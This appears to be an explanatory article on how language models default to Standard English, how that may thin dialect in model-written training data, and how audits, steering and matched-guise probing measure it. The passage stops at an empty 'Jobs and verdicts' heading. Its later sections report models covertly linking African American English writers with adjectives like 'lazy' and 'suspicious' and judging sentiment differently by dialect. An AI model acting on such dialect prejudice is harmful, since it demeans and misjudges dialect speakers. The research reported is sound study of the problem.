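# How language models that default to Standard English produce training data without dialect

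## Dialects, Standard English and models that write training data

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are built on very large language models and usually answer in Standard English, the variety that schools teach and editors expect. They tend to do this even when the user writes in African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Developers now also use such models to write, rewrite and grade training text for later models. If the model that writes the text leaves dialect out, later models will be trained on less of it and may write less of it, even though nobody intended to remove it. Researchers have tested parts of this process with very different methods, and their combined findings do not necessarily establish that the whole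 process occurs.

### Dialect grammar

A dialect is a variety of a language that is tied to a region or community and has its own regular grammar, vocabulary or spelling. Linguists count Standard English as a dialect too, but here the word means only the others. African American English (AAE), for example, has rules that a sentence can break, but a reader who knows only Standard English will take an AAE sentence for a standard one with mistakes in it.

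In African American English (AAE), *Sue be singing* means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. The example comes from the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgins and creoles that also covers AAE. Linguists call this the habitual *be*. Standard English has no verb form with this meaning and needs a word like *usually* or *always*. The habitual *be* also has limits that no list of "errors" would predict. AAE speakers can say *Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands*, since one church after another may have its pool there. They cannot say *That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands*, because a single pool stays where it is and nothing recurs.

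AAE speakers can also drop *is*, so *Sue runnin* means that Sue is running. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a web guide with recordings of AAE speakers, explains that speakers drop *is* and *are* but never *am*. *You going to want to get your coat* is therefore grammatical in AAE, but *I coming over* is not. Other Americans, especially Southerners, drop *are* as well, but among American varieties only AAE omits *is*. AAE speakers can also leave the *-s* off verbs after *he*, *she* or a name, so *Sue eat apples* has the same verb form as *they eat apples*. In *I ain't never had no money no way*, from one of the recordings, every negative word repeats a single negation, as in many other working-class dialects of English.

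Speakers of a dialect do not always use its features. The same person may say *Sue runnin* and then *Sue is runnin*, and some people use AAE only with those close to them. Dialect in text is therefore a matter of how often its features appear, and a loss of dialect may be a drop in that frequency long before any feature disappears.

### The catalogue

Researchers comparing many dialects mostly use eWAVE, the electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English. Its *Introduction*, by Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, describes a questionnaire of 235 features from 12 areas of grammar, such as pronouns, negation and tense. Experts on 77 varieties, pidgins and creoles rated each feature A if it is pervasive or obligatory, B if it is neither pervasive nor extremely rare, C if it is extremely rare, and D if the variety lacks it.

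Each eWAVE entry pairs one feature with one variety and often includes an example. The entry *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Deletion of copula be*, rated A, has the example *But this one not your car*, with *is* missing before *not*. Indian English speakers use the *-ing* form with verbs of knowing and feeling, where Standard English generally does not. The entry *Indian English/Wider range of uses of progressive be + V-ing*, also rated A, has the example *We are knowing each other*.

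The editors condense the ratings into two numbers, attestation and pervasiveness. According to eWAVE's *Invariant present tense forms due to zero marking*, the missing *-s* is rated A in 26 varieties, B in 14 and C in 13. Its attestation is the share of all varieties that have it, which is 53 of 77, or 69%. To calculate its pervasiveness, the editors count an A as 1, a B as 0.6 and a C as 0.3, and divide the total by the number of varieties that have the feature, which gives (26 + 8.4 + 3.9) / 53, or 72%. A missing *-s* is therefore widespread, and common where it occurs. Because so many varieties share it, it is poor evidence on its own that a text is in AAE rather than in one of some fifty other Englishes.

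*New version of eWAVE The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English* (Ehret, 2020) describes the atlas's subject as spontaneous spoken English, whereas models learn from writing. Kortmann and colleagues themselves warn that most ratings are one expert's judgement, because many varieties have few or no collections of recorded speech to check against, and that a label like "Indian English" covers a great deal of regional variation. The atlas also leaves out spelling and vocabulary. All these limitations affected *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), which turned eWAVE features into rules for rewriting standard text. Native speakers found the results exaggerated and often antiquated; an Irish sentence that an earlier project had produced by the same method contained the word *thou*. When Oh and colleagues had linguists rate the features again, based on what users of each dialect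 write today, the new ratings matched eWAVE's for only 34% of features. Text that a program has converted into dialect can therefore be a caricature, and several of the experiments on language models use such text.

### Counting dialect by program

Following dialect through training means counting it, and in a collection of billions of words only a program can do that. The crude way is to search for telltale phrases. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, also count the chances not taken. For each feature their program returns the number of realisations, places where the feature occurs, and the number of opportunities, places where it could have occurred but the standard form stands instead. It adds these up over all the features of a dialect and computes the dialect density:

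density = realisations / (realisations + opportunities)

In *Sue eat apples and she drinks tea*, one of the two verbs lacks its *-s*, so the density for that feature is 0.5. The denominator is useful when a text has no such verbs. A plain count would be zero, which would make the text look standard even though it gives no evidence either way. When there are too few places where a feature could occur, as with spelling, Kou and colleagues use occurrences per 100 words instead.

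Finding the features is harder than dividing them. The habitual *be* looks the same as the *be* in *she will be singing*, and it is rare in the text from which language software learns. *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English* (2022) deals only with this problem. A dropped *is* leaves no word to search for, so the program has to work out from the grammar that something is missing. Some features are mostly lost in writing. In *Sue BIN singing*, the stress on *BIN* means that she started long ago and still sings. Linguists mark that stress with capitals, but most people typing the sentence will not.

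Kou and colleagues checked their detectors against the judgement of a panel of experts, and the two agreed on 28 of 30 model-written replies. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and covers only the tidy prose of chat models. The detectors raised too many false alarms on requests from real users, so the researchers ran them only on replies. They compared the reply to each dialect request with the reply to the same request in Standard English. False alarms should be about equally common in both and so cancel out. An audit of raw web text has no such pairs to compare, and the web is full of typing errors and clipped headlines that look much like a dropped *is*.

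### How developers make a chat model

Developers train a chat model in stages, and model-written text can come in at each of them.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that developers train the model on very large general collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, typically by having it predict the next word. Large collections now contain trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and may well follow a question with more questions. The base model has at least had a chance to learn any dialect that appears on the web pages.

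Post-training teaches the base model to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example requests and replies, and it learns to imitate the replies. If the replies are all in Standard English, the model learns to use Standard English, along with the replies' politeness and layout, whether or not the developers intended it.

Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same request, in which a person or an automated system has marked one reply as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better reply relative to that of the worse one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The labels show which reply is better, but not why. If the better replies tend to be both more accurate and more standard in their grammar, the training rewards both traits.

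Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the rewards are verifiable, a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or whether code runs. In principle, dialect does not affect this check, but the model still writes its solutions in some variety of English, and it starts with the habits it learned in SFT and preference tuning.

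Because training has these stages, "the model learned it from the data" is too vague here. A model may be pretrained on plenty of AAE and still never write it after SFT. Its default reply, given when no instruction mentions a variety, is distinct from what it is able to write.

### How models supply training text

Models supply text for these stages in four main ways, and they differ in how much room they leave for dialect.

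The most direct method is to have a model write the answers that SFT needs, and often the questions too. In distillation, a strong model, the teacher, writes the replies that a second model, the student, learns to imitate. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten, Keh and colleagues, 2025) released 1.2 million questions on mathematics, code and science for which a single teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, wrote every answer. Algebra offers few occasions to use the habitual *be*, so a student learns little about dialect from such a set beyond the fact that solutions are written in Standard English.

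Models also write whole documents for pretraining, such as textbook chapters, exercises, explanations and dialogues. Microsoft's phi-4 is the best-known case. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin et al., December 2024) states that such synthetic data made up 40% of pretraining tokens, counting repeats, and rewritten web pages another 15%. More than half of the tokens in its main training stage therefore came from other models. Textbooks by human authors are in Standard English too, so how much dialect is lost depends on what the generated text replaces. If it replaces forum posts, a good deal of dialect could be lost.

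In rephrasing, a model restates a web page that people wrote, perhaps more cleanly or as questions and answers, and the new version goes into the training set beside the original or instead of it. Su and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used this method in *Nemotron-CC* to build a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Models wrote 1.9 trillion of them, about 30%. Of the four methods, rephrasing needs the most care with dialect, because the rewrite may remove dialect that was in the source. Researchers can measure the share that survives, called retention.

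Finally, models grade the replies used to train other models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Team OLMo, 2025) describes the preference stage of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers collected replies from a range of models and used ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which reply counted as the better one. A grader can affect the dialect of training data without writing any of it, by scoring replies in AAE slightly lower than the same replies in Standard English many thousands of times.

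The percentages have different denominators (answers, pretraining tokens, preference pairs), so adding or averaging them would be misleading. They come from developers who publish their training recipes, whereas the companies behind the leading commercial models rarely give a comparable breakdown. The share of model-written text in those companies' training data is largely guesswork.

### Filters and generators

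Most worries about dialect in training data have been about filters, which are rules or classifiers that discard documents from an existing collection, for instance because they look ungrammatical or offensive. If a filter throws out posts in AAE, the posts still exist, so a researcher can compare the amount of dialect in the discarded and kept documents, and the developer can loosen the threshold.

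Suppose a developer asks a model for a million explanations of everyday topics, and the model writes them all in Standard English. Loosening a filter's threshold would not add any dialect, because the model never wrote any for a filter to discard. To get dialect into the data, the developer would have to ask for it, and the model would have to be able to write it well.

The effect on the mixture can nevertheless be the same. Say that one sentence in a hundred of a collection is in dialect. A filter that deletes half of those sentences brings the share down to about one in two hundred. Keeping every sentence and adding an equal amount of purely standard text from a generator also brings it down to one in two hundred. Someone who audited only the filters would miss the added text entirely. (If students trained on the mixture go on to write the next training set, rare forms may become rarer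 with each round.)

The distinction between removing dialect and never writing it is less clear in real pipelines. A rewrite that replaces its source keeps the content but deletes the dialect as surely as a filter would. A grader works as a filter when developers use its scores to discard web pages, and it shapes a generator when they use the scores for preference tuning. The distinction still matters for any given loss because the two causes have very different remedies.

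The suspicion that generators are pushing dialect out of language models rests on three claims, any of which could be false. The first is that generators write standard text, both by default and when rewriting dialect text. Oh and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that even the strongest models they used kept reverting to standard grammar when told to apply dialect rules. The second claim is that this text enters training sets in amounts large enough to matter alongside the human writing already there. The third is that students trained on it write less dialect than they would have if trained on human text. Testing the third claim directly requires two students that differ only in who wrote their training data.

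## How models reply to people who write in dialect

If generators write Standard English by default, they should also do so when replying to ordinary users. Researchers test this with an audit, in which they send a model messages in a dialect and check how much dialect the replies contain. An audit doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data, so outsiders can run one on a commercial product like ChatGPT.

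### Ten varieties of English

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, reply to messages in Standard American English, Standard British English and eight less prestigious varieties. The messages came from real people's letters, texts, tweets and Reddit posts about everyday life.

They first sent GPT-3.5 about 50 messages in each variety and told it only to respond. For each variety, they had chosen ten distinctive features from linguists' descriptions, and two members of the team looked for those features in every message and reply. The table gives the average of the two counts. Retention is the number of features in the replies divided by the number in the messages.

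| Variety | Retention | Features in replies | Features in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| AAE | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 | 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 | 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

Standard American features survived about 25 times as well as AAE features and about five times as well as Indian ones. The American and British figures are both high because GPT-3.5 defaulted to Standard American English, even with British users, and not because it was matching the way its users wrote. The Standard American features include the *-s* in *that helps*, which a model that writes Standard American English will produce whoever is asking. Eight of the nine British features that survived are points of grammar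 that American English shares. In spelling, where the two standards differ, 45% of the British messages used British forms, but only about 5% of the replies did.

The low figures rest on very few cases. The replies kept one Jamaican English feature out of 51 and one Irish English feature out of 26, so the order of the varieties at the bottom of the table is not meaningful. The features that the replies kept were mostly vocabulary, and often GPT-3.5 was only repeating the user's word. For example, a Kenyan writer mentioned *nyawa-choma* (a dish of grilled meat), and the reply mentioned *nyama choma*. The replies rarely kept grammatical features. Nineteen Kenyan messages left out an article, as in *All I wish you is happy stay*, but only one reply did.

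GPT-3.5 also never used a feature of the eight less prestigious varieties in a reply unless the message contained it. This may matter more for training data than the percentages do, because a model that uses dialect only when it can copy it from the prompt will use none when the prompt is in Standard English. Kou and colleagues report that features of AAE, Singlish and Nigerian English are rare in both chatbot traffic and training data.

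Fleisig and colleagues noticed that retention was higher for varieties with more potential speakers, and suggested that the model had seen more text in them. Their estimates of speaker numbers are crude, since for most varieties they used the country's whole population. Speaker numbers also cannot fully explain the differences in retention. *Perceptions of Language Technology Failures from South Asian English Speakers* (Holt, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that the South Asian Englishes together have more speakers than Standard American English. Yet the model retained only 16% of the features of Indian English, compared with 78% for Standard American English.

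A retention figure also depends on which features the researchers count. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) lists 52 markers of Indian English: 18 words, 18 points of syntax, and 16 pragmatic markers, which express things like politeness or emphasis. An audit of grammar alone would miss about two-thirds of them.

### What native speakers thought of the replies

A reply in Standard English can still be good, so Fleisig and colleagues also had native speakers of each variety rate the replies on five-point scales. Speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties rated them 19% worse for stereotyping than speakers of the two standard varieties did, 25% worse for demeaning content, 9% worse for comprehension and 15% worse for condescension. These percentages are differences between average ratings, not the share of replies that had each problem.

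Ratings varied more across dialects and measures than the averages show. AAE speakers, for instance, rated the replies they received as no more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties rated theirs. Speakers of Indian English gave some of the worst ratings for demeaning content and the lowest for warmth and friendliness. Replies to the less prestigious varieties were rated about 10% more respectful, possibly because people associate Standard English with respect.

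Some of these gaps may have little to do with dialect. Each group rated only the replies to its own variety, and groups may use a five-point scale differently. A letter from Jamaica also differs in much more than grammar from a Reddit post about an American city. To rule out such differences, a researcher needs the same message written in two varieties.

### One request and its reply

Kou and colleagues wrote their requests in pairs, one in dialect and one in Standard English. In one dialect request, someone who usually buys theater tickets complains about *my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies*, adds that *the budget been canceled this month*, and asks, *Do y'all have any tips?* The Standard English version has *keeps*, *has been* and *you* but is otherwise identical.

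Suppose the model replies, *If your sister keeps dragging you to the movies and the budget has been canceled, remember that a matinee costs less.* This invented reply is the kind that the audits describe. The advice is fine, and the model interprets *keep* and *been* correctly, but it changes them to the standard *keeps* and *has been*. It also uses the standard *-s* on *costs*, a verb that the user never wrote.

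The density formula from the previous section measures this. If we count only the missing *-s* and the dropped *has*, the request has two realisations (*who keep* and *budget been*) and one missed opportunity (*my boss says*), so its density is 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. The reply has three opportunities and uses none, so its density is 0. A reply that matched the user's dialect would contain something like *your sister, who keep dragging you*.

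If a model repeats the user's sentence before answering it, its reply will contain dialect that it did not produce on its own. Kou and colleagues therefore score only the text outside quotations and outside any four-word sequence that the reply shares with the request. By that stricter standard, some of what GPT-3.5 retained, like the Kenyan dish, might not count.

The form of a reply also affects how much dialect can show in it. A chatbot might answer with a list of commands, such as *Try a matinee* and *Ask about memberships*. These have no *-s* to leave off and no *is* to drop, and they are as grammatical in African American English (AAE) as in Standard English. Chatbot prose may look standard partly because advice calls for sentences like these.

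Writing requests in pairs again risks caricature, because a person or program has to produce the dialect version. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) carries the same risk because it generates its dialect text from each dialect's grammar and vocabulary.

### Choosing between two continuations

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses tweets written by AAE speakers. The tweets, each at least ten words long, came from an existing collection that had identified African American accounts from their location and networks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English and then back into AAE, producing 17,479 sets of an original, a standard version and a back-translation. Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the sets, and in 91.3% of these, all three agreed on whether the versions meant the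 same thing.

The researchers then tested six open models with between 14 and 70 billion parameters: Gemma-3, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. None of them is a leading model today. They split each tweet and its standard version into a beginning (the context) and an end (the continuation). For the context *But I ain't doing no dishes*, five of the six models chose the standard continuation, *I'm going to stay in my room*, over *Imma stay in my room*.

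Besides asking the models to choose, the researchers computed how probable each model rates each continuation. Their measure, called the log-probability bias, has two parts:

b(standard) = log P(standard continuation | standard context) − log P(AAE continuation | standard context)

b(AAE) = log P(AAE continuation | AAE context) − log P(standard continuation | AAE context)

Each part is positive when the continuation that matches the context is more probable. The bias is the average of b(standard) − b(AAE) over all pairs. It is zero when a model favours the matching continuation equally strongly in both contexts, and large when the standard continuation tends to be more probable in both.

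The bias measures how far standard text is ahead overall, not whether a model adapts to the user's dialect. In a made-up example, the standard continuation leads by 12 after a standard context and by 6 after an AAE context. Then b(standard) is 12, b(AAE) is −6 and the bias is 18. This model does respond to the user's dialect, since the lead is halved after the AAE context. A second model that ignores the context and gives the standard continuation a lead of 9 both times also has a bias of 18.

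On a multiple-choice test set of 2,000 pairs, Phi-4 chose the African American English (AAE) continuation after 10.9% of standard contexts and 39.3% of AAE contexts. AAE contexts made Phi-4 much more likely to choose AAE, but it still chose Standard English after most of them, as did the other five models.

The choices are not very stable, however. Gemma-3 chose AAE after AAE contexts in 63.4% of cases on the full collection but in 42.9% on the test set. It also had the highest log-probability bias of the six models, so a model can evidently assign AAE text a very low probability and still choose it fairly often when asked which continuation fits.

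All six models assigned higher probability to the standard continuations, even after AAE contexts. Some of this gap may come from who wrote the text rather than from its dialect. People wrote the AAE continuations, typing errors included, whereas Gemini wrote the standard ones, and language models tend to assign higher probability to model-written text than to human text. A comparison with the back-translated AAE, which Gemini also wrote, would help separate the two explanations.

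To see which features triggered the strongest preference, the researchers sorted the AAE sentences into four classes and compared the average bias. Bias was highest in all six models for what they call syntactic features, especially negative concord, as in *ain't nobody*. Preverbal markers, such as the *done* in *she done finished*, also had fairly strong effects. Auxiliaries, like *we was* and *finna*, and aspect markers, such as the habitual *be*, had weaker effects. The ranking fits the low standing of the double negative in school grammar. But sentences with negative concord may differ from the others in other ways, such as how many words change in translation, so the feature itself may not be the cause.

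The researchers also tested comprehension by asking each model whether the original tweets and their translations were positive, negative or neutral. They looked only at tweets where the model gave the same answer for the original and the back-translation. Gemma-3 gave a different answer for the standard version of 13% of these tweets, and Llama 3.1 for 48%. A model that labels or grades text could therefore treat the same message differently depending on its dialect.

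The audit measured which of two given endings a model favours. Despite its title, it did not show models correcting anyone's writing. The results are strong evidence that these models produce standard text more readily than dialect, but weaker evidence of what they would write to a user, because continuing someone's tweet is a different task from replying to it.

### Steering a model towards AAE

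The same researchers also tried to shift the preference without retraining the models, using a method called activation steering. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. If hidden states differ consistently between AAE and Standard English, adding that difference to the hidden state should push the model towards AAE.

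The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of contexts through each model, subtracted the hidden state for the standard context from the one for the AAE context, and averaged the results. This gave them a dialect direction for every layer. To decide where to use it, they blurred the AAE words in the input with random noise and then restored the original hidden state at one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where this did most to bring back the AAE continuation. While the model runs, a program changes the hidden state at those layers:

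new state = old state + β × w × dialect direction

Here β is the overall strength of the push, and w gives more of it to the layers that mattered most.

With steering, the models chose the AAE continuation after AAE contexts 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Phi-4's rate, for example, rose from 39.3% to 58.3%. Fine-tuning on matching continuations, the best of the alternatives, gained only 6 to 12 points. Steering was also on for standard contexts, but the models still chose the standard continuation about as often as before. The main side effect was that Phi-3's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 19% on standard text.

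In a further test, the models wrote their own continuations for 200 AAE contexts, and three native AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered versions without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered version in 9.8%. They found the steered text exaggerated in 5.1% of cases, compared with 35.2% for the unsteered text. The raters belonged to the research team, so an independent panel would be more convincing, but the blind comparison guards against the most serious bias.

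Steering requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who generates training data with an open model could use it, but an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot. The researchers tested the method on tweets, so it is unclear whether it would work for the explanations and answers that developers mostly generate.

### Matching style without matching dialect

Other research seems to contradict these audits. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, concludes that chatbots match their users too much. She studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, and for each kind of word asked how much likelier a reply is to contain it when the user's message does:

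convergence = P(reply contains it, given that the message does) − P(reply contains it)

For English function words, such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 and users responding to it averaged 0.035. For common nouns, the averages were 0.442 and 0.141. People talking to each other in two comparison collections scored about the same as the users, so ChatGPT's scores were the unusual ones.

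Those conversations used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Fleisig and colleagues also audited. Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a user writes *I ain't got no money* and ChatGPT answers *If you do not have any money*. By Blevins's measure, the reply matches the message because both contain a negation, but it has none of the message's AAE features. A model can closely follow a user's topic, vocabulary and even sentence type while putting everything into Standard English.

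The gap extends beyond dialect to social class. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), Bassignana and colleagues found that models adjust their style only slightly to users' class, often produce a caricature, and imitate the upper classes better.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, offer a hint about the cause. They took eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and had them fill in one speaker's turns in existing dialogues. They then compared the results with what the person had said. The models often matched the length and word choice of the other speaker's turns more closely than the human had, but the instruction-trained versions generally did so less than the base versions, except in repeating proper nouns. Something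 in post-training apparently weakens this tendency.

Researchers can learn little more than this from replies about where the standard default comes from. "Post-training" covers several stages with different data, and an audit of a finished chatbot has no base model for comparison. Comparing different models does not help much either, because they differ in many ways besides their use of synthetic data. Phi-4, whose developers drew more than half of its main training tokens from other models, might be expected to have an unusually strong standard default. In the AAE test set it chose the matching continuation 39.3% of the time, more often than Mistral (29.5%) and slightly less often than Llama 3.1 (41.3%), but these figures neither support nor undermine the idea that synthetic data is to blame.

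Models newer than those of 2024 still default to Standard English, at least for AAE. Kou and colleagues found almost no AAE in the replies of five chatbots in use in 2026, although the same chatbots answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin.

### What speakers want

Many people who write in dialect may want a reply in Standard English, so such a reply is not necessarily a failure. Some AAE speakers reserve the dialect for family and friends, and a company's chatbot that answers in AAE may sound like a stranger putting on an accent.

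The raters in Fleisig and colleagues' study disagreed about chatbots replying in dialect. One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by chatbots reproducing AAE, and a Singaporean called a reply in heavy Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", but a speaker of Nigerian English was glad that ChatGPT was "responding like people like me". Some of the discomfort was about bad imitation rather than imitation itself, since the ratings for stereotyping got worse when the researchers told the models to match the user's style.

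Sandoval and colleagues studied this question in *My LLM might mimic AAE but when should it?* (2025). According to Kou and colleagues' summary, the Black American participants wanted to choose whether a chatbot used African American English with them. That supports neither a chatbot that always mirrors its users' dialect nor one that never does.

Unlike answering an AAE question in Standard English, "improving" a user's message to a friend by standardizing it replaces the user's own words. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites work by Basoah and colleagues (2025) in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

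### A good reply can be a poor sample

A Standard English reply is often the right one, but it can still be bad training data. If 100 AAE speakers ask a chatbot for help, and 70 want an answer in Standard English while 30 want one in AAE, a model that always replies in Standard English satisfies most of them. But if a developer keeps those exchanges as training examples, none of the replies will be in AAE, even though 30 of the users wanted one that was. The examples don't record what each user wanted, and a student model trained on them gets only examples of AAE requests answered in Standard English.

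Even if everyone who writes to a chatbot in dialect wants a reply in Standard English, the replies together are a poor sample of how people write English. People write differently to a bank than to their sister, and the web contains some of both. Chatbot replies come from only one kind of occasion, an assistant answering a stranger. If model-written text displaces forum posts and personal messages, the training data loses the kinds of writing in which people use dialect.

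Having chatbots reply in each user's dialect would not necessarily fix the lack of dialect in training data. A Singlish reply that a Singaporean finds cringeworthy is a poor example for a student to learn from, and probably worse than none. Text that dialect speakers wrote for each other avoids this problem.

The audits do not show what a student model would learn from replies in Standard English, because none of them trained one. It might learn to write Standard English whatever the user writes, or it might learn this only for chat and keep the ability to write AAE from its pretraining. The users' messages and everything else that people have written in AAE still exist, so the 3% retention of AAE features in GPT-3.5's replies does not mean that 97% of the AAE disappears from the next training set.

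## Tests for covert prejudice against dialect speakers

Researchers use the term "covert prejudice" for negative judgments that dialect alone triggers, without any mention of the speaker's race or origin. For example, a chatbot can reply politely and helpfully to a message in African American English (AAE), yet assign a high probability to the word *lazy* when a researcher has it describe the writer. Audits of replies miss this because ordinary replies don't describe the user.

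Prejudice concerns how a model or a text portrays dialect speakers, which is separate from whether their dialect appears at all. A thousand generated stories in which every burglar speaks AAE would contain plenty of both dialect and prejudice, while a thousand algebra solutions in Standard English would contain neither. A model could also be free of prejudice and still never write AAE, simply because it learned to reply from examples in Standard English.

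### Matched-guise probing

Sociolinguists have long tested people's prejudices with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge what each speaker is like. In the strictest version, one person makes both recordings, so only the language or dialect differs. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique to language models and called it matched-guise probing. *Nature* published a version of the study later that year.

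The researchers started with 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a Standard American English translation from an earlier project. One tweet begins *I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream*, and its translation has *I am* instead of *I be*. They put each version into an unfinished sentence that never mentions race, such as *A person who says "..." tends to be*. They then measured how probable the model made each of 37 adjectives, including *lazy*, *musical* and *intelligent*, as the next word after each version. They used nine wordings of the prompt because small changes can shift these probabilities unpredictably.

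For each adjective *x* and each wording, they computed an association score over all *n* pairs:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | prompt with the AAE text) / P(x | prompt with the standard text) ]

Suppose there are only two pairs. In the first, *lazy* has a probability of 0.4% after the AAE text and 0.2% after the standard text, so the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. In the second, *lazy* has a probability of 0.3% after both, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The score for *lazy* is the average of the two logarithms, about 0.35. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE, a negative score means it associates the adjective more with Standard English, and zero means dialect makes no difference on average.

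Because the score uses ratios, it does not depend on how common an adjective is in general. It also does not measure how often the model would produce the word. In the example, the model would continue with *lazy* at most once in 250 tries, whichever text it was given.

The translations do not match the tweets perfectly. One annotator mistook *finna* ("about to") for *finally*, and another used *guy* in place of a word that many readers consider a slur. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from something other than dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on AAE and standard tweets that were not translations of each other. Those tweets also differ in topic, which is more realistic but makes it harder to tell what causes a difference in scores. The overall results were similar.

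### Stereotypes from the 1930s

The study covered twelve models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All are now outdated; the newest was the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

To interpret the adjectives, the researchers used the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which psychologists asked Americans to choose the five adjectives from a list of 84 that best described various ethnic groups. Another team repeated the survey in 2012. The 37 adjectives in the model tests come from that list. The researchers also tested overt stereotypes by replacing the tweet with a mention of race, as in *A person who is black tends to be*.

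| Who or what was asked | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| People in 1933, about African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People in 2012, about African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-3.5, race named | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-3.5, AAE text | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
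| GPT-4, AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives when race was named, but only unfavourable ones when given AAE text. The researchers then measured how well each model's ranking of adjectives for AAE agreed with each survey, on a scale where 1 means the top five are identical and in the same order, and about 0.16 is expected by chance. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 survey but only 0.23 against the 2012 survey, which is not reliably better than chance. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 also agreed most with the 1933 survey and least with the 2012 one. The comparison excludes GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release probabilities for all the adjectives.

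Hofmann and colleagues concluded that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the models judged tweets, while the people surveyed described a named group. By 2012, many of those surveyed may also have hesitated to choose an insult. To find out whether models are more prejudiced than people, researchers would have to give people the same tweets and unfinished sentences.

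Lists of top adjectives also don't show how large the effect is. The researchers measured stereotype strength as the average score of the adjectives that people chose in 1933 minus the average score of the rest. GPT-3.5 had the highest value of the models they could measure, 0.187, which means AAE raised the probability of the stereotyped adjectives by about a fifth relative to the others. For the four GPT-2 models, the increase was about a tenth. Although the preference is consistent across thousands of texts, it is slight in any single text.

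### Typing errors, other dialects and single features

A model might associate AAE with *stupid* and *ignorant* only because it treats any unusual spelling or grammar as a mistake. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues damaged the standard tweets by altering each word with a probability of 25%, for instance by adding a letter or deleting the word. The damaged tweets had a stereotype strength of 0.048, compared with 0.097 for AAE, although they were much harder for the models to predict. So errors alone produce about half the effect, though the researchers point out that random damage sometimes creates real AAE features, such as a missing *is*. An error that does not occur in AAE, *he am going*, had no effect.

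In a comparison of the same stories in three dialects, stereotype strength was 0.029 for African American English (AAE), 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was not distinguishable from zero. The pattern was weaker in individual models. For T5, even AAE had no significant effect, and for RoBERTa, Indian English (0.046) came close to AAE (0.053). The adjectives used to measure stereotype strength are those that Americans chose in 1933 to describe African Americans, so a low score for Indian English shows that models do not apply those stereotypes to its speakers, but they may well apply others.

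To isolate grammar from everything else in a tweet, the researchers tested short phrases that differ in one feature, such as *she be drinking* and *she's usually drinking*. All eight AAE features tested evoked the stereotypes. Habitual *be* had the strongest effect (0.111), followed by *finna* (0.070), and the missing *-s* on verbs had by far the weakest (0.013). In another test, sentences with at least three AAE features evoked the stereotypes more than twice as strongly as sentences with one.

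This ranking differs from the one in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, where the habitual *be* had one of the weaker effects on models' preference for standard continuations. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that the features that most worsen models' judgments of a speaker may not be the ones models most often avoid writing.

The tests with damaged text, other dialects and single features used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might still be reacting to errors in general.

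### Jobs and verdicts

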